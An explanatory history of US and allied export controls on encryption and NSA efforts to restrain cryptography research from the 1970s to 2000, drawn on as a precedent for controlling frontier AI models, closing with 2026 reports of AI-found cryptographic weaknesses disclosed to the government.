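# Lessons from cryptography export controls for restricting dual-use AI capabilities

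## What did the controls on encryption cover, and how did they work?

From the 1970s to 2000, the United States and its allies restricted the export of strong encryption, meaning encryption that no known attacker, including a government, can break in practice when people use it correctly. US law treated it first as a weapon and later as a dual-use good, one with both civilian and military uses. Software companies, researchers and civil-liberties groups opposed the restrictions for most of the 1990s, and by 2000 the US government had dropped most of them. In June 2026 it turned to export controls again, this time for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The encryption controls are an obvious, though imperfect, precedent because they also tried to restrict something that people can copy and send electronically.

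### Encryption and keys

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number that a fixed procedure, the algorithm, combines with the message. In symmetric encryption, the older kind, sender and recipient use the same key. An attacker who knows the algorithm but not the key can try every possible key. Each bit added to the key's length doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the time needed to try them all. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tests a million keys a second can try them all in under thirteen days. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would take about 2,300 years, and trying every 128-bit key about 10^25 years. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, uses a 56-bit key.

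A long key does not guarantee security, because a flaw in the algorithm or a badly chosen key can still leave the encryption weak. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study that Congress ordered, describes a British product that accepted keys of a single character.

Symmetric encryption also has a practical problem, because the two parties must secretly share a key before they can use it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way round this in 1976. In public-key encryption, each person has a pair of mathematically linked keys. Anyone can use the public key, which the owner shares freely, to encrypt a message, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. If the keys are long enough, working out the private key from the public one takes an impractical amount of computation. A shopper and an online shop that have never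 dealt with each other can therefore set up a secure connection over an open line. Because public-key encryption is slow, software generally uses it only to share a new symmetric key, then uses that key to encrypt the rest of the communication.

The lengths of symmetric and public keys are not comparable. Someone attacking a public key looks for a mathematical shortcut instead of trying every possible key, so public keys have to be much longer. In *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* (1996), the export-control lawyers Altman and McGlone cite a panel of cryptographers that recommended at least 90 bits for symmetric keys and at least ten times that for public keys.

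An encryption algorithm that protects a bank transfer protects a dissident's letters, a drug dealer's accounts and an army's orders just as well. The OECD's *Inventory of Controls on Cryptography Technologies* (1998), a survey of its 29 mostly wealthy member countries, acknowledged that the OECD's own guidelines did not settle how governments could let legitimate users benefit from cryptography without empowering criminals. Using cryptography for authentication was much less contentious. Authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, but hides nothing from an eavesdropper. The export controls targeted confidentiality, and over time US officials moved products that only provided authentication out of the strictest category.

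### Two lists and two departments

The strictest category was the US Munitions List. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the President designates "defense articles", a task the President has delegated to the Secretary of State (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) required the department's approval before items on the list could be exported. Encryption fell under Category XIII, which covered devices and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". The regulations also covered technical data, which included a description of an algorithm that a machine could not execute directly, while the same algorithm written as computer code counted as a product.

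The Commerce Department kept a separate list, the Commerce Control List, for dual-use goods. Its authority came from the Export Administration Act. When the Act lapsed in 1994, the President kept its rules in force by executive order.

Exporters faced much looser controls if a product was on the Commerce Department's list than if it was on the State Department's. According to the National Research Council, Commerce could refuse a licence only on specific grounds, such as a high likelihood that the goods would end up in a forbidden country. It had 120 days to decide, and the law required it to consider foreign availability, meaning whether a comparable product existed abroad. Exporters of products on its list often needed no prior approval. The State Department could refuse a licence because an export was against the national interest. It had no deadline and could disregard foreign availability,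 and no court reviewed its licensing decisions.

### From product to licence

Suppose a US company in 1995 wanted to sell a program with an encryption feature to a customer in Germany. It first had to check whether the program fell under one of the exceptions that moved a product to the Commerce list. Altman and McGlone count nine in the ITAR, of which exporters commonly used five: banking and money transactions, access control (such as cash machines that protect a PIN), data authentication, fixed data compression, and the decoding of pay television and similar broadcasts. These exceptions depended on the purpose of the encryption and set no limit on its strength. Officials still asked about strength, because very strong encryption in a simple device suggested that someone meant to use it for something else. From 1992, mass-market software with 40-bit keys could also move to the Commerce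 list.

When it was unclear which department's list governed a product, the company asked the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction ruling. A ruling in favour of Commerce was valuable because the government then reviewed the product only once. Such a ruling usually covered only the object code, which customers run and cannot easily modify, while the source code, which programmers can read and change, generally stayed on the Munitions List.

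Altman and McGlone write that the State Department relied "almost entirely" on the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which products needed a licence and what the policy on them should be. The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, and it had more technical expertise in encryption than any other part of the government. Companies therefore went to the NSA first, often while they were still designing a product, and negotiated over the product's features. The agency would sign non-disclosure agreements, but it generally would not promise a licence for a product that did not yet exist.

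This helps explain why officials and companies disagreed so much about how long licensing took. Officials counted a few days or weeks from the formal application, while companies included the talks that came before it. The National Research Council heard of one company that wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts expected routine approval, but more than a year later the company was still waiting.

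The NSA's consent did not guarantee approval either. When a US bank sought to send encryption to its branch in China, the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. Encryption was legally a munition, so sanctions on arms sales applied to it, even when the buyer was American and the purpose was to protect American business.

Each licence named the recipient and the permitted uses, and the exporter had to write those limits into the sales contract. Breaking them exposed both parties to civil and criminal penalties, and the foreign buyer could also be banned from receiving further US exports. Before 1983, every shipment of encryption needed its own licence. In 1983 the government began to issue distribution licences, which covered many users through a foreign distributor. From 1994, a US seller could get similar treatment without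 a foreign distributor.

The State Department was more lenient with some customers than these rules suggest, generally licensing encryption stronger than 40 bits for US-controlled firms abroad and for banks of any nationality. But this practice was unwritten, and companies could not always find out in advance whether a given customer qualified. An applicant who was refused might never learn why, because some of the reasons were classified.

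### What counted as an export

Mailing a disk of encryption software to another country counted as an export, and so did carrying one abroad. The controls also applied when a foreign buyer sent a US product on to a third country. Until February 1996, an American who took a laptop with encryption software on a business trip abroad needed a temporary export licence for it.

An export could also take place without anything leaving the country. An older text of the ITAR, archived by the privacy group EPIC, defines export to include disclosing technical data to a foreign person, "whether in the United States or abroad". Lawyers call the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country a deemed export. A foreign national was anyone who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, such as an engineer on a temporary work visa. The controls left out information already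 in the public domain and general principles taught in schools. Even so, the National Research Council found that people were often unsure whether they could lawfully teach a cryptography course with foreign graduate students in the room. Officials seldom enforced these rules, so the problem was small in practice, but people could still break the law without knowing it. The Commerce Department's regulations also have a deemed-export rule, but it makes an exception for encryption source code, according to the University of Northern Iowa's *Export Controls*.

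Posting software online fitted the definition worst of all. If someone in California put an encryption program on a server there and someone in Norway downloaded it, it was unclear whether anybody had exported it, and at which moment. The Council could find no formal document that settled the question. It found a letter of March 1994 in which the State Department appeared to accept two arrangements. The server could admit only users in the United States and Canada, or the program could sit in a file whose name changed every few minutes, with the current name displayed beside a notice that the software was for US and Canadian use only. The letter gave formal guidance only to its addressee. The OECD reported in 1998 that British and Dutch controls applied only to tangible goods, and so not to downloads, while Japanese and Danish controls covered downloads too.

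### Use at home: the United States and France

All of these rules concerned what left the country or reached a foreigner. US law never banned the domestic use of encryption, and anyone in the United States could make, buy or sell it at any strength and import it freely. The closest thing to a domestic obligation was that manufacturers of encryption software had to register with the State Department even if they did not intend to export it.

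France went much further. A 1990 law required prior authorisation to use, supply or export encryption that kept messages confidential, but only a declaration for encryption used solely for authentication. The authority in charge reported to the Secretary General for National Defence. A 1996 amendment let people use encryption for confidentiality without authorisation if a licensed "trusted third party" managed their keys. The third party had to surrender the keys to the authorities when the law required it, and suppliers still needed authorisation. These rules were in force in September 1998, when the OECD completed its survey and France expected to license the first trusted third parties within weeks.

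Unlike France, most OECD members did not restrict the domestic use of encryption, and Belgium had passed a law in 1997 declaring that it could be used freely. However, 27 of the 29 members controlled its export.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

They did so largely because of commitments to one another. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, dated from 1950 and existed to keep arms and strategic technology from the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies. *Crypto Law Survey*, by the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, lists seventeen members: the United States, Japan, Australia and most of NATO. CoCom classed encryption as a strategic good. In 1991 it decided to allow the export of mass-market and public-domain software, including encryption, and most members followed the decision, but the United States kept its own, stricter rules.

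CoCom dissolved in March 1994 because the Soviet bloc, its target, no longer existed. Its former members kept using its lists until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it. Thirty-three countries approved the new arrangement in July 1996, including former Warsaw Pact states such as Poland and Hungary. It is looser than CoCom and has a small secretariat in Vienna. Members agree by consensus on a munitions list and a dual-use list, which includes encryption. Each member enforces the lists through its own law and decides for itself when to require a licence. Members report refusals to one another, and must also notify the others if they license an export essentially equivalent to one that another member has refused to the same customer within the past three years.

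National governments had considerable discretion in applying the controls. A general note to the Wassenaar lists exempted software that was in the public domain or on ordinary retail sale, but Australia, New Zealand and France declined to apply the exemption to encryption.

### Timeline, 1975–2000

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1975–77 | The US government proposes, then adopts, the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard |
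| 1976 | Congress passes the Arms Export Control Act; Diffie and Hellman publish the idea of public-key encryption |
| 1980 | Researchers begin sending cryptography papers to the NSA for voluntary review |
| 1983 | Distribution licences allow exports to many users under one licence |
| 1990 | Authentication products move to the Commerce list |
| 1991 | CoCom frees mass-market software; Philip Zimmermann releases PGP, a free program for encrypting email |
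| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys becomes eligible for the Commerce list |
| 1993 | The White House announces the Clipper chip, which would give the government a way to obtain users' keys |
| 1994 | CoCom dissolves |
| 1995 | Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sues for the right to publish encryption software |
| 1996 | Wassenaar replaces CoCom; President Clinton orders the transfer of commercial encryption to the Commerce list |
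| 2000 | A Commerce Department rule lifts most remaining limits on commercial encryption |

### Terms from AI

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it has learned, plus comparatively short code for running them. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file and, with suitable hardware, run the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. With hosted access, the model runs on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests and get back the output without receiving the weights. A developer can cut off a hosted user at any time but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

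## What reasons did governments give for restricting encryption?

US officials defended the controls on both foreign intelligence and crime-fighting grounds. They often made the two arguments together, but Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, asked Congress in her *Statement for the Record* (1999) not to confuse them. The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and export controls directly helped it do so. The FBI worried mainly about encryption inside the United States, where the controls did not apply.

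### Foreign intelligence

The NSA's case rested on the record of codebreaking. In the Second World War, American codebreakers learned from Japanese naval messages that Japan planned to attack Midway, which gave the US Navy time to concentrate its ships there. The Allies also read the position reports of German submarines, which helped them win the battle for the North Atlantic shipping lanes, as Brookings' *Deciphering the cryptography debate* recounts. *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1996 study, includes a more recent example from 1988, when President Reagan disclosed decrypted Iraqi military messages to prove that Iraq had used poison gas against the Kurds.

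The Council said encryption threatened this work in two ways. Strong encryption could make a message unreadable, and even weak encryption, if widely used, would make interesting messages much more expensive to find. Suppose one intercepted message in 1,000 is interesting, intercepting a message costs X, and decrypting one costs Y. If only the interesting message is encrypted, finding and reading it costs 1,000X + Y. If every message is encrypted, analysts must decrypt all of them to learn which one is interesting, and the cost rises to 1,000X + 1,000Y. The NSA therefore had reason to care about both how strong encryption was and how many people used it.

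McNamara told Congress in 1999 that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted. Encryption had mostly required cumbersome hardware used by governments and armies, but software was making it easy for adversaries who had never used it. She argued that these adversaries would adopt it sooner if Congress lifted the controls immediately. Intelligence also goes out of date quickly, so a message that takes too long to decrypt may be as useless as one that nobody can decrypt. The NSA's director, Mike McConnell (1994), had made the same basic case to the Senate.

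Licensing also let the NSA learn what companies were exporting, to whom and for what use, because they had to submit their products for review. The National Research Council concluded that gathering this information was one of the controls' two main purposes, along with delaying the spread of strong encryption. Officials could also use the process to influence the design of commercial products.

The argument was stronger for some targets than for others. US export controls could do little about major powers, which designed their own encryption, or about the foreign traffic that the NSA already intercepted but had no known way to read. The controls mattered more for smaller governments, companies, terrorists and traffickers, who were likely to use whatever they could buy. Officials also disagreed about how useful political intelligence was. Some senior policy makers read every report they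 could get, while others found that the reports arrived too late or added little to public sources. The Council's members, several of whom had held senior government posts, were divided in the same way.

### Wiretaps and seized files

Throughout the mid-1990s, FBI director Louis Freeh argued for restricting encryption on law enforcement grounds. In *Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh* (1997), he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the spread of unbreakable encryption "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". He wanted products to include key recovery, also called key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the user's key and gives it to the police when the law requires. He did not ask Congress to keep strong encryption from the public.

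Wiretaps were valuable because other ways of gathering evidence were worse. Juries tend to see a defendant's own description of a crime as fair evidence. Informants often have criminal records or have made deals with prosecutors, so defence lawyers can attack their credibility. An agent has to risk entering a building to plant a hidden microphone, which usually picks up only one side of a telephone call. The police can also use a wiretap to prevent a crime if they understand the conversation in time. Freeh's main example was a plot to bomb the United Nations building and two road tunnels in New York, which the FBI disrupted while the plotters were mixing explosives. In written answers to a Senate subcommittee, the NSA (1994) said that the Justice Department credited wiretaps with more than 20,000 felony convictions since the early 1980s.

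Freeh also made a constitutional argument. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches but lets the police carry out reasonable ones, usually with a judge's approval. He argued that this balance would be lost if the police could no longer read what a judge had authorised them to intercept or seize, and that the government's decisions about encryption, or its failure to make them, might be partly to blame.

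His evidence that this was already happening was thin. Between 1995 and 1996, the number of cases in which encryption frustrated the FBI's court-authorised surveillance rose from 5 to 12. Over three years, the number of the bureau's computer-related cases that involved encryption or password protection rose from 20 to 140, or from 2 to 7 percent of cases with electronically stored information. The three-year figures do not separate encryption from ordinary passwords, which are often much easier to get round. In 1996 the National Research Council had found that criminals' use of digitally encrypted voice calls was not yet a significant problem. It thought encrypted files were a larger threat to the police than encrypted calls, because investigators seized records far more often than they tapped telephones.

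Critics questioned officials' claims about what wiretaps accomplished. Most orders concerned drugs or gambling, and in 1988 none concerned arson, explosives or weapons. But these figures covered only ordinary criminal wiretaps. Surveillance of suspected spies and foreign terrorists usually fell under a separate law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and the government published little about it beyond the number of orders, which averaged over 500 a year.

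Export controls were an odd tool for the FBI's purposes, and Freeh said they existed mainly to protect national security and foreign policy. The controls still affected Americans because most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions of a product. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how the Clinton administration used this reluctance to influence what companies sold in the United States.

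Freeh was willing to go further. *Freeh Testimony 7/25/96* (1996), a mailing-list post that reproduces his statement to a Senate committee, reports that he told one senator he would seek mandatory controls if voluntary key escrow was not widely adopted. He would also ask for import controls if strong foreign products entered the country in large numbers. In September 1997 he urged Congress to require key recovery in encryption sold within the United States, but the administration did not adopt his position, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Encryption Debate*.

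The administration also cited allied governments' fears that American encryption would hamper their own police. The NSA told the Senate that it took these fears into account but that they did not drive US policy.

### Why officials thought delay was enough

One objection to the controls was that anyone could already get strong encryption. Senator Patty Murray told the NSA in 1994 that she had downloaded an Austrian program using DES, the 56-bit US standard, to a laptop in her Senate office. US companies could not sell comparable programs abroad, so she asked how the controls kept criminals and terrorists from getting such software.

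The NSA replied that serious users would not trust software from the internet, because it might contain viruses, programming errors or deliberate flaws that they could not detect. It also argued that spies, terrorists and criminals mostly wanted equipment that was easy to get, easy to use and compatible with other people's. Freeh similarly conceded that nobody claimed key recovery would stop every criminal or spy from using something else.

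The controls could therefore be useful even if some people got around them, so long as they kept strong encryption from becoming the default. Someone who wants to encrypt a telephone call needs the other person to have compatible equipment. If every telephone encrypts calls automatically, even careless criminals are protected. William Crowell, then the NSA's deputy director, summarised the position in a heading in his 1997 House testimony: "Despite Being Available, Encryption is Not Being Widely Used".

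The National Research Council found this reasoning plausible. Programs that only encrypted were less convenient than encryption built into general-purpose software, so fewer people used them and they posed less of a threat to intelligence gathering. Few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in, while US companies accounted for more than half of world sales of information technology. Restricting a fairly small number of US companies could therefore affect what people used worldwide.

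But delay worked best against people who wanted some security and had neither the money nor the patience to arrange it themselves. Wealthy criminals, such as drug cartels, were among the people officials most wanted to eavesdrop on, and the Council expected them to adopt encryption well before others did.

Senior intelligence officials who spoke to the Council accepted that signals intelligence, the interception of communications, would become less productive in the long run as encryption spread. They wanted to delay this loss while their agencies developed other methods. The Council thought the controls had slowed the spread of encryption somewhat, though it could not separate their effect from that of the public's general lack of interest in security.

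### The security case against the controls

Opponents argued that restricting encryption would make crime and espionage easier. Jerry Berman, who ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told a House subcommittee that US policy denied computer users the technology they needed to prevent crime and protect themselves online (*Prepared Statement of Jerry Berman*, 1997). On this view, there were security interests on both sides of the debate, so it was wrong to describe it, as people usually did, as privacy against security.

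The National Research Council agreed that the description was misleading. Encryption that protects a company's trade secrets from thieves helps the police prevent crime, and encryption that keeps intruders out of the banking system, the power grid or air traffic control protects national security. In 1995 the National Counterintelligence Center, a US intelligence body, reported that foreign collectors were intercepting faxes through government-owned telephone companies. Faxes then made up about half of all overseas telecommunications. The Center found that technical operations, including computer intrusions, interception and the exploitation of weak encryption, accounted for the largest share of US corporations' losses of economic and industrial information.

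One company told the Council about a break-in at a multinational's customer support offices in China, where the intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage. But the export rules had hampered encryption there, because a Chinese company owned the site and it did not easily qualify for the lenient treatment that US-controlled firms received. Weak encryption abroad could also expose information from the United States, since a thief can attack whichever end of a connection has the poorer protection.

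Civil libertarians also feared that the controls would give governments, in the United States and elsewhere, unprecedented powers to intrude on private life. Weak encryption that let the NSA read a terrorist's messages would let a foreign government read a dissident's just as easily.

Officials acknowledged that encryption was useful. In *Summary of Testimony of Robert S. Litt* (1997), Robert Litt of the Justice Department supported the spread of strong encryption but called it a serious threat to public safety if it made no allowance for police access. The disagreement was largely about whether the harm to investigations and intelligence would be serious enough to justify weaker protection for law-abiding users.

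### What the wiretap figures showed

Congress later required officials to report how often they encountered encryption on criminal wiretaps, starting with the year 2000. That year, federal and state authorities completed 1,190 wiretaps and encountered encryption in 22 of them, under 2 percent. They were able to obtain the text of the communications in all 22, according to the U.S. Courts' *2000 Wiretap Report*. Arnold Reinhold's *No encryption in federal wiretaps in 2003* (2004) noted from the official report for 2003 that officials reported encryption on one state wiretap and no federal ones. From 2000 to 2011, officials reported 109 encounters with encryption, none of which prevented them from obtaining the text. The next annual report recorded the first cases in which encryption did prevent this, according to The Verge's *Government wiretaps foiled by encryption for the first time*.

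These figures are hard to reconcile with Freeh's warnings of immediate danger, but they are weaker evidence about the 1990s than they seem because reporting began only in the year the government lifted most of the controls. A low number of encounters might mean that officials had exaggerated the threat, or that the controls had helped keep encryption out of ordinary telephones. The reports also left out FISA surveillance and seized computers, and the law did not require officials to explain how they had obtained the plain text. Nor did the figures include cases in which investigators decided against a wiretap because they expected encryption to defeat it.

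The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) reported that state wiretaps encountering encryption fell from 22 in 2014 to 7 in 2015, although state courts authorised 21 percent more wiretaps. For 2020, the U.S. Courts (2021) counted 398 encounters with encryption among 2,377 authorised wiretaps, about one in six, and officials failed to decipher the messages in 383 of them. Where investigators encountered encryption, Freeh's prediction for wiretaps had largely come true, but some twenty years after he made it. The reports do not show how many investigations failed as a result, since the police may have had other evidence.

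### The National Research Council's study

*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council report edited by Kenneth Dam and Herbert Lin, examined the government's case for restricting encryption more thoroughly than any other study of the time. Congress requested it in November 1993, and the Defense and Commerce departments paid for it. Dam, a law professor at the University of Chicago, chaired a committee of 16 that included Ann Caracristi, a retired NSA official, and Martin Hellman, the co-inventor of public-key encryption, as well as people from banking, computing and telecommunications. The full committee met for 23 days, held public sessions and heard from government agencies, companies and civil-liberties groups.

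Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had full security clearances and received classified briefings. They concluded that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information. Secret details mattered for particular decisions, such as how to treat a given country, but were not essential to understanding why the policy existed or how it should change. The committee published no classified version or annex. This finding undercut the common defence that critics of the controls would agree with the government if they knew what it knew.

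The whole committee also agreed that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It thought that widespread use was inevitable in the long run and that government should manage the transition. But it accepted that encryption would impede some investigations and intelligence work, and it recommended relaxing export controls gradually and keeping some to "buy time" for the agencies to adapt.

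The committee could not tell whether an agency had withheld information or had nothing more to report. But it believed the agencies had cooperated, partly because they had every reason to present their best evidence and partly because members with earlier access to classified material heard nothing that contradicted what they knew. Even with this access, the committee found no clear written statement of national encryption policy beyond some very general ones. It also could not find an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit on mass-market exports, which it thought was probably a political compromise.

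Officials had a serious argument for keeping some of their evidence secret. Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, wrote in 1982 that the reasons for protecting information were often more sensitive than the information itself. After press reports in 1986 that the United States had deciphered Libyan messages about a bombing in West Berlin, Libya changed its codes and bought advanced encryption equipment from a Swiss firm. But this secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking the intelligence case. McConnell offered the Senate further reasons for the controls only "in an appropriate setting". McNamara testified at a July 1999 hearing, and Congress published the record with the classified material deleted, according to a LEXIS-NEXIS abstract. The public record does not show how many of the NSA's targets relied on exported American products, or how much intelligence the agency would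 have lost if those targets could have bought stronger ones.

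## Could governments stop researchers from publishing?

Controls on encryption products achieve less if anyone can read in a journal how to build them. Before the mid-1970s this hardly concerned the NSA, because few people outside government studied cryptography. Then researchers at Stanford and MIT began publishing important results, and the agency spent several years looking for a way to restrain them. In the end, it asked for their cooperation. In late 2026 it made a similar request to AI companies, whose models had found weaknesses in encryption that people rely on.

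### Public-key cryptography and the Meyer letter

Diffie and Hellman described public-key encryption in a 1976 paper, "New Directions in Cryptography", published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society. The NSA accepted that they had worked without classified material. But it regarded the technique as classified, according to the agency's internal history, declassified in 2009 (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014). In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA, a public-key system devised by Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT. The three offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

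The NSA had missed a chance to interfere. Rivest developed RSA with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic science, and the NSA had reviewed and approved the application. According to the internal history, Rivest's wording was so general that the agency did not spot the threat.

In July 1977 an IEEE member named J. A. Meyer wrote to warn the society that it and its authors might be prosecuted for publishing and exporting articles on a subject covered by the ITAR, the State Department's arms-export rules. He named no authors, but he listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director that summer, denied that it had tried to suppress research. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary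 Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October, so Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether they could go ahead. Hellman acknowledged that secrecy about cryptography had been very useful in the Second World War. But he argued that businesses now needed encryption for their computers, and that leaving them without it also threatened national security. He had earlier tried to keep out of the NSA's way, but its staff would not tell him which areas of research to avoid.

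Schwartz concluded that publishing the research would not in itself break federal law. The main risk was that a prosecutor could argue that a public talk was an export under the Arms Export Control Act, and it was unclear whether such a case would survive a First Amendment challenge. As Hellman remembered it, Schwartz added that Stanford would defend him but could not go to jail for him. Schwartz also advised against letting the students, Merkle and Pohlig, speak, because the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills. They wanted to present anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman gave their papers, and the government did nothing.

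### The secrecy orders

The government had a more direct power over inventors who applied for patents. Under a 1951 law on invention secrecy, the Patent Office could order them not to disclose their inventions. In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later, the Patent Office told Davida that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The office did not justify the order, set an end date or tell him whether he could appeal. Carl Nicolai and other Seattle engineers also received a secrecy order, for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell.

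The inventors' protests got wide press coverage. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order that October. Such orders were of limited use against academics anyway, because the Patent Office could act only after someone applied for a patent, and a researcher could publish in a journal without applying for one.

### The Justice Department's opinion

In May 1978, while Davida's order was still in force, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told President Carter's science adviser that Meyer's reading of the export rules was legally unsound. The office's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* concluded that requiring scholars to obtain a licence before disclosing cryptographic ideas was a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication. US courts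 presume such rules unconstitutional, and this one lacked meaningful safeguards.

The opinion covered scientists who worked without government supervision or support. The office was more specific in 1981, according to *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984). The government could require a licence from someone who helped a foreign company develop sensitive technology. But it generally could not require one from a university lecturer, or from an engineer discussing theory with foreign friends at home, merely because a listener might take the information abroad. The office allowed exceptions in special circumstances, "such as a grave and immediate threat to national security". It also wrote in 1984 that it could not conceive of a constitutional way to restrict the export of information that was already public.

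This advice was internal to the government and did not bind the courts, which took up the question in the 1990s. The State Department kept its licensing rules for technical data, so researchers still could not be certain whether they could legally publish. But any official who carried out Meyer's threat would have been acting against the Justice Department's view of the law.

### Inman looks for another way

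Inman was puzzled that academics cared about encryption, because he thought the only early buyers apart from governments were drug dealers. He went to California to ask, and researchers there told him that commercial computer systems would need encryption and that the government was not going to provide it. He came to understand their reasons, but he still worried about the effect on the NSA's foreign eavesdropping.

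According to Wallerstein, the NSA also feared that a paper could alert foreign governments to flaws in their own codes or help them attack American ones. The second risk was serious because encryption equipment stays in use for decades. In 1982 some US machines dated from shortly after the Second World War, while the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

An internal panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade researchers and companies to cooperate. The panel thought the damage was already too serious to do nothing. Inman first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons. But Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, the Carter administration was wary of limiting academic freedom, and the bill did not pass. Hellman doubted that such a law could have worked anyway, because researchers who expected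 a paper to be blocked would give a hundred talks about it first.

Research grants gave the NSA another way to influence research. In 1977 the NSF had agreed to show it proposals for cryptography research if the NSA explained any objection. In 1980 Inman told the NSF that publishing the likely results of two proposals, from Adleman and Rivest, would seriously harm national security, and he suggested that the NSA discuss funding them itself. Adleman protested because he feared his work would be classified. The NSF funded both researchers, but Adleman's award required him to show it any results that might need to be classified and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing them. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated different ones. The government could attach conditions to its grants that its lawyers thought it could not impose on researchers it did not fund.

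### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered requiring authors to send every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication. They rejected this idea, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary, and partly because they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

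Under the plan they adopted, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers did not have to take part, and those who did could ignore the result.

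Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He argued against any restraint, pointing out that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as support for government control.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two had implications for national security, and in both cases the agency and the authors reached an agreement. Wallerstein attributes some of this success to the unusual nature of the field. Only a few dozen researchers worked in it, most of them knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Because the NSA used cryptography itself, it could quickly tell whether a paper mattered. It also seldom wanted to stop one, so authors gave up little by cooperating.

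The numbers do not show that the scheme could have held back an important discovery. Anyone determined to publish could decline to take part, and the papers most damaging to the NSA, on public-key encryption and RSA, had appeared before the scheme began. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might be published anyway, and it expected the danger to grow as businesses drew more researchers into the field.

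The review lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. An arrangement among a few dozen colleagues did not suit a field in which companies developed encryption for their own products. By then the NSA had other ways to influence civilian cryptography. It had persuaded the Office of Naval Research to coordinate grants with it, and it strongly influenced national standards. In the 1970s it had tried to get IBM to cut the key of the future DES standard from 64 bits to 48, and they had settled on 56.

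Inman later said that his fears had been exaggerated. People adopted the new methods more slowly than he had expected, so less foreign traffic became unreadable. Asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies' information as well as the government's. Hellman had made a similar point to Stanford's lawyer in 1977. A National Academy of Sciences review had reached a similar view by 1982, as Dam and Lin recount, concluding that "security through secrecy" would chill research and weaken American technology so much that security would suffer.

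### The findings of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found using its model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic described both attacks in detail. According to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither affected any system in use.

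It handled later findings very differently. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, in a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the US post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries.

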